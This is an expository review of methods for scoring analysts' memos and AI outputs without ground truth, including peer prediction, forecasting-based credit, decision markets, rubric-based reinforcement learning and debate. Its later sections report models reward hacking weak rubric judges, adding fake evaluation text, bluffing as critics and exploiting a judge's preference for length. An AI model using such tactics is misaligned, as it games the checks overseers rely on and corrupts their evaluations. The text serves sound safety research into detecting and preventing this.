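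Analysts can score well without a serious model. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, consider students who grade each other's essays. Reading an essay carefully takes effort, but anyone can see its length and formatting at a glance. If everyone grades by length, they will agree perfectly. Similarly, if analysts all predicted success for every city above a certain population, they would score 0.50, while two careful analysts with independent errors would score 0.18. If population were unrelated to the outcome, a careful analyst among others who used the population rule would score 0. Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme based only on the reports, without advance information about how they should be distributed, can guarantee that careful, honest reporting earns the highest reward. Such a scheme can't distinguish the intended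 signal from one that takes little effort to observe.

Language models make poor independent analysts because they tend to make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but multiple-choice questions avoid that problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered such questions wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Better models may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate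 models agreed more often on the same errors.

The most direct test on reasoning comes from Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. A small model predicts one participant's answer twice, with and without seeing another participant's answer. The second participant's score is the increase in the logarithm of the probability. The answers included their reasoning and typically ran to 300–1,000 words. Within each subject area, Qiu and colleagues compared the average scores with the share of correct answers:

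| Subject | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

The participants were older models, but the pattern counts against using the method for policy analysis, which often resembles the humanities more than physics. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the method works better in science because participants there start from more similar beliefs. In another test, they used four copies of a model and told some of them to deceive. When at least two were deceptive, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones. But when a much smaller model made the predictions, honest answers still scored higher with two honest copies and two deceptive ones.

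Opinions about policy also come in degrees. An analyst who gives the charge a 55% chance of working may have to choose between "works" and "fails". *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds that schemes that reward honesty when people hold one of two clear opinions generally stop rewarding it when beliefs vary in degree, because people near the borderline can gain by misreporting.

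### What the proposed remedies fix

If the city's name is enough to match two memos, the council can first give the predicting model the basic facts. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this for reviews by giving the model a synopsis of the item under review, so a review earns credit only for what it adds. This penalised reviews written by language models more effectively than the version without a synopsis. Giving the model the basic facts about the city would remove the credit for S0, but not the credit for a mistake that both analysts make after reading the same brief.

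*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) describes a scheme by Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck that also pays careful reviewers for predicting what hasty ones will say. Careful reviewers then have less reason to imitate the hasty ones. The scheme assumes that careful reviewers can see everything the hasty ones see.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, with enough participants and predicting models, honesty is close to the best strategy even when their prior beliefs differ. The proof requires limits on how far those beliefs differ, and it doesn't cover groups that collude. A council that asked fifty models would still have little diversity if the models had learned from much the same data.

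Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, drops the second analyst. Overlap between peers only sets a lower bound on what each knows about the task. In the last row of the table of analysts, each has a mutual information of 0.30 with the truth but only 0.18 with the other. Robertson instead runs one model repeatedly. Take its answer for one city. Let m be the number of reruns on that city until the same answer comes up again, and n the number of runs on randomly chosen cities until it comes up. The score is

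H(n − 1) − H(m − 1), where H(k) = 1 + ½ + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0.

If the answer comes up on the first rerun for the same city but only on the third run for other cities, the score is H(2) − H(0) = 1.5. Averaged over many trials, the score equals the Shannon mutual information between the task and the answer. A model that answers S0 for every city always has m = n = 1 and scores 0. The score does not penalize a model for making the same mistake about a city on every run. Long memos almost never repeat word for word, so somebody has to decide which ones count as the same answer.

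None of these remedies rewards an analyst who is the only one to find the flaw in the traffic model. Gao and colleagues propose one that could. With some fixed probability, a trusted evaluator also assesses the item, and the analyst's pay depends on agreeing with that evaluator. Otherwise the analyst gets a flat fee. Gao and colleagues prove that adding any of the suitable peer-prediction schemes they knew of to these spot checks would increase the number of checks needed. The council could trust a clerk to check what year the neighbouring city's metro line opened. But it would need someone whose judgement it trusts more than the analysts' to assess whether drivers here will react as drivers did there.

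## Do forecasts show what an explanation adds?

Suppose an analyst finds that 16 of 20 earlier charges cut traffic by at least 15%, and so gives S2 a probability of 0.8. The analyst also adds a page to the memo on how drivers weigh money against time. Even if the forecast scores well, the page may deserve no credit, because the analyst would have reported 0.8 without it. To test the explanation, the council could give it to another forecaster and see whether that person's predictions improve.

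Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Predictive Credit* with language models, which forecast the results of small machine learning experiments. Each experiment changed one part of a program's set-up and measured how much the program's performance changed.

### One forecaster, three contexts

For each experiment, the same forecaster makes predictions in three contexts:

- **D**: a description of the data, the measurements so far and the planned change;
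- **M**: the description plus the explanation that a model wrote for this experiment;
- **S**: the description plus an explanation written for a different experiment.

If R is the average error in each context, R_D − R_M measures how much the explanation adds to the description, and R_S − R_M measures how much better it fits this case than a borrowed explanation does.

One experiment let a program look at larger fragments of each molecule in Tox21, a public dataset on how chemicals behave in toxicity tests. According to the explanation for this experiment (the matched one), performance would fall because the program would confuse different fragments, whereas the borrowed explanation, taken from a repeat of the experiment with a different random seed, implied a rise. The forecast changes were −0.003 from the description alone, −0.013 with the matched explanation and +0.001 with the borrowed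 one. Performance fell by 0.020, so the errors were about 0.017, 0.007 and 0.021. The forecast with the matched explanation was therefore closer than the other two, by about 0.010 and 0.014 respectively.

The borrowed explanation would help the council recognise boilerplate. If a memo's only explanation is that people do less of what costs more, a forecaster would learn just as much from the same sentence in a memo about another city, and R_S − R_M would be close to zero. This would show that the explanation contains nothing specific to this city, but not that it is empty, since a correct general law also helps everywhere.

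### Agreement without accuracy

The full study covered 336 experimental states: 120 in a controlled setting, 72 from Tox21 and 144 from OpenML, a public collection of datasets. Each forecaster answered twice in each context, so Ning and colleagues could also measure drift, the difference between its two answers. On Tox21, the explanations reduced drift but hardly changed the error. The researchers later repeated the test with a second model, DeepSeek V4 Flash:

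| Forecaster | Context | Drift | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Description | 0.01004 | 0.02056 |
| | Matched explanation | 0.00357 | 0.02041 |
| | Borrowed explanation | 0.00411 | 0.02023 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Description | 0.00704 | 0.01823 |
| | Matched explanation | 0.00278 | 0.02020 |
| | Borrowed explanation | 0.00288 | 0.02013 |

With V4 Pro, drift fell by 64.5% with matched explanations and by 59.1% with borrowed ones. Matched explanations did not detectably change V4 Pro's error, and the data are compatible with anything from a 15% decrease to a 13% increase. With V4 Flash, the error was 11% higher with matched explanations. In another V4 Flash run, all seven versions of the explanations again gave a higher error than the description alone.

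Forecasters can come to agree without becoming more accurate. Suppose traffic will fall by 10%, and two forecasters predict 6% and 14%, so each is wrong by 4 points. Both then read a memo that argues for 14% and adopt its figure. Now they agree, but each is still wrong by 4 points. The council is worse off, because the average forecast has gone from exactly right to 14%. The explanations on Tox21 included numerical targets, and in an exploratory test these numbers alone reduced drift, so the forecasters may have been anchoring on them.

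One could object that the forecasters simply can't use explanations. To check this, the researchers wrote notes that disclosed a mechanism they knew to be real. In 40 new tasks, the planned change would help a lot if the data followed a curved pattern and slightly hurt if they followed a straight line, and the note stated which pattern it was. Errors and drift are in percentage points:

| Context | Drift | Average error |
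|---|---|---|
| Description | 0.77 | 6.39 |
| True mechanism | 1.28 | 3.80 |
| False mechanism | 0.67 | 8.15 |

The true note reduced the error by 2.60 points, so the method can detect a useful explanation, at least when the hint is this strong. Drift was lowest, meaning the forecasters were most consistent, after they read the false note, and highest after they read the true one. A council that asked a model the same question several times and trusted the memo that produced the most consistent answers would have picked the false explanation.

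The other two settings also offered little support for the explanations. In the controlled setting, 109 of the 111 explanations that predicted a direction predicted an improvement. They were right 58.6% of the time, while always predicting an improvement would have been right 57.7% of the time. On OpenML, the step that extracted the explanations' content failed for over half of them, so the forecaster received blank forms. When V4 Flash read the original notes instead, its error was 0.0831 with the matched note, 0.0826 without a note and 0.0820 with a borrowed one.

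These results don't show that models' explanations are generally useless. Both forecasters and the model that wrote the explanations belong to one family, DeepSeek V4, and all the experiments were small computations. On OpenML, V4 Pro did no better from the description than it would have by always predicting no change, so it may have been too weak to benefit from a good explanation. The borrowed explanations on Tox21 and OpenML were also very close substitutes for the matched ones, because they concerned the same change to the same task. In the controlled setting, where the borrowed explanations concerned a different change, the matched explanation led to a lower error on one of the two outcomes, 0.19 against 0.24. Part of that gap probably came from the borrowed explanation misleading the forecaster, since the error with no explanation was 0.23.

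### What accurate forecasters write

Forecasting tournaments allow a different comparison, between explanations and the accuracy of the people who wrote them. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, analysed 55,463 forecasts with written rationales from a geopolitical tournament held between 2011 and 2015. GPT-4o scored each rationale from 0 to 2 on 60 patterns, such as whether the forecaster used statistics or relied on gut feeling. Ten patterns were too rare to use. A regression combined the rest into one score, with these as the largest weights:

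| Accuracy of | Counts in favour | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| A single forecast | Forecast and rationale align (0.023), inevitable or impossible (0.011) | Extreme confidence (−0.019), confirmation bias (−0.010) |
| A forecaster over a season | Forecast and rationale align (0.046), timing (0.032), agreement with teammates (0.025) | Oversimplification (−0.036), forecast and rationale misalign (−0.031), inside view (−0.027) |

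"Inside view" means analysing the case at hand without looking at precedents. The individual weights are hard to interpret, since "inevitable or impossible" counts in favour of a forecast while "extreme confidence" counts against it.

The combined score correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at 0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation. Much of the rest is luck that nobody could predict from the text. Averaged over a season, the correlation was 0.51. The score was much better at identifying bad forecasts than good ones. Forecasts in the lowest ninth by combined score were worse than the crowd by 0.13 on the Brier score, and those in the third-lowest ninth by only 0.04. Above that, accuracy hardly changed with the combined score. A council could therefore use such a score to reject the weakest memos, but not to choose among the others.

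On a subset of these rationales, human ratings correlated less with accuracy than the model's score did (0.07 against 0.23). The human ratings correlated much more strongly with a measure of length (0.62), which was almost unrelated to accuracy. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model saw the forecaster's probability and the human raters didn't. In a newer dataset, with questions that resolved in 2025, human ratings did slightly better than the model's score at the level of single forecasts (0.19 against 0.16) but worse at the level of forecasters (0.33 against 0.46).

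Karvetski and colleagues point out that these are correlations. Careful people may forecast well and also write careful rationales, even if reading those rationales would not help anyone forecast better. Past accuracy is also a better guide than the score for forecasters with a track record. Its correlation with accuracy in the next season was 0.70, compared with 0.55 for the score.

### Values and distant outcomes

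Traffic counts can't settle whether the city should prefer less traffic to cheaper driving. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014), experts predict what each option would lead to, and the decision-maker supplies the preferences. Two councillors could accept the same forecasts about traffic and about costs to low-paid drivers and still vote differently. If the memo argues that fairness to those drivers matters more than cleaner air, its forecasts can't show whether that argument is any good.

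Questions in the tournament stayed open for weeks or months, but some outcomes are so distant that the answer comes too late to be useful. If the memo predicts that the charge will move jobs out of the centre within twenty years, the council could instead ask about an early sign, such as the number of empty shops after two years. But someone would then have to judge whether empty shops predict job losses, and that may be the most doubtful step in the argument.

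### Choosing what to predict

An analyst who is allowed to choose the questions can look accurate without knowing anything about traffic, by picking easy ones. For example, anyone can predict that about half of the next thousand tosses of a fair coin will be heads, even though nobody can predict the next toss.

*A Theory of Selective Prediction* (Qiao and Valiant, 2019) shows that a simple method can forecast an average in any series of numbers between 0 and 1, even if an opponent chose the series in advance. The forecaster watches the series and must predict, once, the average of an upcoming stretch, but can choose when to predict and how long the stretch is. The method picks a block length and a position at random, then predicts that the next block will have the same average as the last one. For a series of 2ᵏ numbers, the expected squared error is at most 1/k. The method works because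 a series can't vary a lot at every scale at once. If daily values jump about wildly, for example, the monthly averages tend to be stable.

The guarantee improves very slowly. For 1,024 days it is 1/10, and a guarantee of 1/100 would take 2¹⁰⁰ days. Real traffic is much more regular than the worst possible series, so an analyst could do far better with the same method. If somebody else fixes either the date or the length of the stretch, the guarantee disappears, and every method has an expected error of at least 1/64 on some series, however long the series is. Restricting the dates can also remove the guarantee. *Online Prediction with Limited Selectivity* (Liu and Qiao, 2025) proves that if the gaps between permitted dates keep doubling, the worst-case error never shrinks towards zero.

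The council should therefore set the questions and the dates itself. If it can't, it can at least score forecasts against a naive baseline, such as "the same as last month", so that easy questions add almost nothing to the score.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

If an analyst forecasts that the charge will fail because the buses are full, the council may buy more buses, and the charge may then succeed. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give the example of a Covid forecast. Suppose the government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases is above one half, and distancing always works. Then a high forecast leads to few cases and a low one to many, so no forecast can be right.

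In other situations, several forecasts would all be right. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes a probability p that a bank will suffer a run. Readers react, and the actual probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% each make themselves true. None of them gets the best expected Brier score, where lower is better:

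| Published forecast | Actual probability of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A forecaster who cared only about the score would announce that a run was certain. The forecast would be wrong by 5.4 points and would help cause the run. The Brier score is proper, but this guarantees that honest forecasts score best only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper score, there are cases where the only self-consistent forecast isn't the one with the best score. In their simulations, errors of more than 5–10% were common.

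Conditional forecasts solve part of the problem. A forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it can be true however the government reacts, provided that the forecast affects cases only through the decision on distancing. The analyst could likewise forecast traffic with and without extra buses. But Boeken and colleagues show that ordinary proper scores don't generally reward honest conditional forecasts, because the forecaster can influence which condition occurs.

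### The option nobody chose

The council faces the same difficulty with its two memos. It can ask both analysts how likely traffic is to fall by 15% under the charge and under bus lanes, but it will see the result of only one option. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues study markets in which experts revise such forecasts in turn, and each is rewarded by how much their revision improves on the previous forecast's score. The decision-maker then picks an option, and only the forecasts for that option are scored.

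Their example is about hiring, but it also works for the council. Suppose the current forecasts are 60% for the charge and 80% for bus lanes, and the last expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If she says so, the council builds bus lanes, where she hasn't changed the forecast, and she earns zero. If she claims bus lanes have only a 65% chance, the council introduces the charge. She is then paid for correcting 60% to 70%, and her lie about bus lanes is never tested. The council ends up with a 70% chance of success instead of 80%.

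To remove this incentive, the council can choose at random, with known probabilities, and divide each score by the probability of the option it chose. If bus lanes had a 5% chance and the council builds them, it multiplies the score by 20. In expectation the two factors cancel (0.05 × 20 = 1), so each forecast counts as much as if its option were certain to go ahead. Here is what the expert expects to earn, measured as the reduction in the Brier score:

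| Her forecasts for the charge and bus lanes | Council picks the higher forecast | Council picks at random and reweights |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 80% (honest) | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 70% and 65% | 0.0100 | −0.0125 |

Chen and colleagues prove that such a market cannot avoid this randomness. A scoring rule that makes honesty the only best policy exists if and only if every option always has some chance of being chosen. Suppose bus lanes have no chance of being chosen, and two experts disagree only about bus lanes. Both expect the same payment for any given report, because they agree about every option that could be chosen. If one of their two honest reports has a higher expected payment, one expert does better by lying, and if the two have the same expected payment, neither expert loses anything by giving the other's report.

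The council must therefore leave some chance of adopting the option with the worse forecast. It can make that chance small, but if the chance is 1 in 1,000, the score must be multiplied by 1,000 when that option is adopted, and the most the council could have to pay grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. The theorem also assumes that experts don't care which option is adopted. An analyst who has campaigned for the charge might accept a bad score to get it.

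Other schemes avoid the random choice by changing what experts do or know. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen and colleagues show that a single expert can have a good incentive to recommend the best option if the payment depends on how well the recommended option turns out. The council would then get a trustworthy recommendation, but no tested forecast for the option it rejected. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) has experts report simultaneously. None of them knows what the others will say, so each expert still sees some chance of any option being chosen, even though a fixed rule determines the decision from the reports.

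Few councils would decide on a congestion charge by lottery, but a national government could use one more easily, for example to choose which 10 of 30 cities introduce a charge and which 20 build bus lanes. Every city would then have a known chance of each option, the weights would be only 3 for a charge and 1.5 for bus lanes, and analysts could be scored on their forecasts for both options.

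## Do the substitutes hold up when models are trained against them?

A rubric or critic that works when a council grades a dozen memos may fail when a developer uses it as a reward to train a model. The developer scores the model's answers by the thousand and makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 ordinary memos, of which 300 are good. It passes 270 of the good ones and 35 of the bad ones, so 93.5% of its verdicts are right. The 35 bad memos it passes all touch on every topic the council listed but make no definite claim about any of them. A model in training will sooner or later produce a memo like this, and learning to do so is much easier than learning to forecast traffic. If the model then writes only such memos, the judge will wrongly pass every one.

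In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) treat a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Noise does little lasting harm because it favours different answers each time, but a bias consistently favours the same trait, so training can reinforce that trait. They define reward hacking as the bias term rising on average while true quality stays flat or falls.

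A judge's biases also carry over easily from one question to the next. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained some models on maths problems using a language model's verdicts as the reward (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback) and others using the correct answers. Both groups got higher rewards on the problems they had trained on than on new ones, but the gap was much smaller for the models trained on verdicts. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on all questions, while mathematical skills are more specific.

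### A judge that credits what is absent

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric. A judge decided whether the answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

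A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the answers but did not influence training. The three come from different companies, but GPT-5.4 has the same maker as both training judges and may share some of their blind spots.

On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 82.9% of the medical criteria and 75.8% of the scientific ones. The strong judge agreed on about 92% of both. To see what training added, Mahmoud and colleagues looked every 25 steps at the criteria for which the model had just begun to get credit. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

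| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These figures are conservative because one panel member's approval is enough to clear a case. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge kept improving to the end.

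The wrongly credited criteria fall into three groups of similar size. In a memo about the congestion charge, they might look like this:

- The rubric asks for the size and date of the fall in traffic, and the memo gives only the size (36.0% of cases were of this kind).
- The rubric asks why the neighbouring city is comparable, and the judge infers a reason that the memo never states (34.6%).
- The rubric asks for a forecast of revenue, and the memo merely mentions money (29.4%).

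In all three, the judge credits the writer with a commitment that isn't in the text. A memo that says little more than S0, "the charge may affect traffic", could therefore score as high as a much more informative one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

Few developers can afford to run a panel throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no judge. They show the model the rubric, let it write an answer, and measure how much less probable that answer would be if the model hadn't seen the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet rubrics' requirements without seeing them. In all four runs, the correlation between this measure and the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the measure levelled off or reversed in mid-training, around the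 time the panel's scores peaked, while the training judge's scores kept rising. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training. But it only measures how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so it can't detect a bad rubric.

### A rubric that leaves out what matters

After the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three judges compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Judges without a rubric also have biases, but the usual bias towards length would have helped the trained model, whose answers were much longer.

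The make-up of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. It is easier to list what an answer should mention than all the ways it could go wrong. During training, the share of content criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This is only a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues leave the obvious experiment, changing the weights, to later work.

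An invented rubric for the congestion memo shows how the incentive works:

| Criterion | Weight | Short, accurate memo | Long memo with invented figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a percentage for the fall in traffic | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Compares the city with another | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Discusses buses | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Discusses low-paid drivers | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Contains no false figures | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 9 |

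The long memo has the opposite fault from S0. It rules out a lot, including things that are true. The specifications that models wrote when their reward no longer depended on verification had the same fault.

### Planting a weakness in the judge

Nobody knew in advance which weaknesses the judges in these runs had. Wang and colleagues built a testbed, CHERRL, in which they add a weakness themselves. One judge scores the answer normally. A second adds 0.5 to the score if it finds a planted feature, which can be certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. The model trains on the total, and the researchers also track the first judge's score.

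They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on two datasets, with a bonus for one of the four features in each run. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to earn the bonus, and its total score, including the bonus, kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. In the other two, the feature was probably too rare for the model to come across it in time.

The model found the bonus as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. The timing depended on whether the feature went together with good answers early in training. Wang and colleagues measure this with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if successful answers have the feature more often than unsuccessful ones. On the instruction-following dataset, the results were:

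| Planted feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The three runs on the other dataset roughly fit the same pattern. If it holds for memos, a model will first learn to add features that raise the judge's score and that good memos also tend to have, such as exact figures and citations. A developer would be slow to suspect that these features were inflating the score.

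Hacking can leave a model worse than it was before training. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after ordinary training, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

### Changing the rubric at every step

A rubric is easy to game partly because it stays the same. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, point out that criteria such as "well-organized" also recur across many rubrics, so a single template can satisfy all of them. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, grade the model's answers to separate medical questions. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%. Greater strictness could explain lower scores from Claude, but not scores that fell while GPT-4o-mini's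 rose.

Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to a science question reached the maximum length. The training judge rated these answers highly even though they had almost no content.

The remedy is to leave out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step. All the answers to a question are scored on the same criteria, so they remain comparable. Suppose one answer leads its rivals by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four. If the method drops each criterion half the time, both lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, so its standard deviation is 2, while the second's is only 1. Models learn a behaviour more slowly when its reward is noisier, so the model should be slower to learn a trick that satisfies one criterion than to learn a general improvement.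 Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

These are Claude's scores for the same model size, in per cent. "Late" is the average over steps 400–600:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

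Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. A developer who could afford Claude's grades would do better to stop training at the peak, with or without dropout.

Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which make dropout less effective. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each is dropped half the time, all three disappear together in only one step out of eight. Dropping them as a block removes the requirement in half of the steps, and this raised the late scores further in both subjects at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers lowered late scores instead, to 27.0 in medicine compared with 28.2 for the unchanged rubric. Dropout also can't add a criterion that the rubric's author forgot.

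### When a critic helps

A critic can object to faults that no rubric lists, but the judge still has to use the objection well. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract logic puzzles. A model proposes an answer and argues for it. In debate, a second copy of the model then agrees or disagrees. The baseline, called consultancy, has no critic. A weaker model judges whether the answer is right.

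The score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything does badly. The last column shows how much adding the critic changed it, in percentage points:

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
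| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes could easily be due to chance. The gain for Qwen3.5-122B also depended on the prompt, and fell to 7.3 points with a simpler one. In the three pairings where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers.

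Elasky and colleagues found a gain only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairings without a gain, and the judges checked answers much less often after seeing a critic's claims.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique worked about as well as a full debate. With only five pairings, the two conditions are hard to separate from general ability. A later post by the same team, *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), adds mathematics problems and restates the condition as a minimum level of judge capability.

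### Training the writer and the critic together

In those tests, neither the proposer nor the critic had learned anything about the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained both to win the judge's votes. The proposer, a copy of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, solves a competition-style maths problem, and the critic, another copy, criticises the solution. The judge is a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, for example, the proposer earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. These rewards don't depend on the correct answers, so the researchers could use those answers to measure how often the judge was wrong.

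| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward rose |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between the judge alone and the correct answers, or about 45%. Kenton and colleagues care more about the last column, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when the peak has come.

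Without a critic, the solver learned to add text made to look like part of the evaluation. About 90% of its solutions contained such text by the time training was 30% complete, and the judge's reasoning became shorter and more superficial. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell steadily. With a critic, it stayed stable for much longer. Slower learning may explain some of the delay, since the runs with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate and used half of each batch to train the critic.

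The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, its critiques grew longer and longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long text. Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance, but they also keep the critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Asking the critic to be honest isn't enough. One version was told to confirm correct solutions, and it often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end.

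Several variations show how much the details matter:

- With the normal judge, a rebuttal from the solver added nothing, as in the tests without training. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic mostly bluffed, and a rebuttal helped the judge resist.
- In preliminary runs, a critic that didn't train alongside the solver was no better than none.
- Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking than asking about one, although comparisons had worked better than separate scores when Motwani and colleagues trained a model to write fiction.
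- When the reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth, the critic improved only slowly. Another version, rewarded for its own verdicts, learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so the difficulty was in persuading the judge.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who also trained debaters on maths with a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose in that study too, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve, and cut the model's reasoning short. Kenton and colleagues see this as a key difference, but neither study tests whether it explains the different outcomes.

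A solver can improve even while its judge gets worse. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 50% of wrong ones, but only 30% and 5% after the critic learns to bluff. If 80% of solutions are right, the share of correct verdicts falls from 82% to 43%. The judge is still more likely to accept a right solution than a wrong one, by 25 points instead of 40, so the solver still gains by being right. A developer who only wants good solutions might accept this, but a council couldn't if it wanted to rely on the critic's objections.

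### A flaw that nobody can locate

Debate can also fail when the judge is careful and the critic is honest. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

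Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses a huge number that a mathematical test has shown not to be prime, although nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that the huge number has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. They think a judge could learn to distrust this trick. But they believe that, for every physics question they were studying, a debater could build a version that looks just like an honest argument.

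Suppose the forecast in a memo depends on forty assumptions, one of which is false. The critic knows from experience that the forecast is wrong but can say only that each assumption has a 1 in 40 chance of being the false one. A judge who checks ten of them has a 25% chance of finding it. An honest memo with forty true assumptions would look much the same to the judge, because a hostile critic could still insist that one was false. If the judge sides with the critic, honest writers lose when their arguments are long, and if the judge sides with the writer, dishonest writers win. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only when an argument is short enough to search for errors, or when its conclusion would hold despite a few of them.

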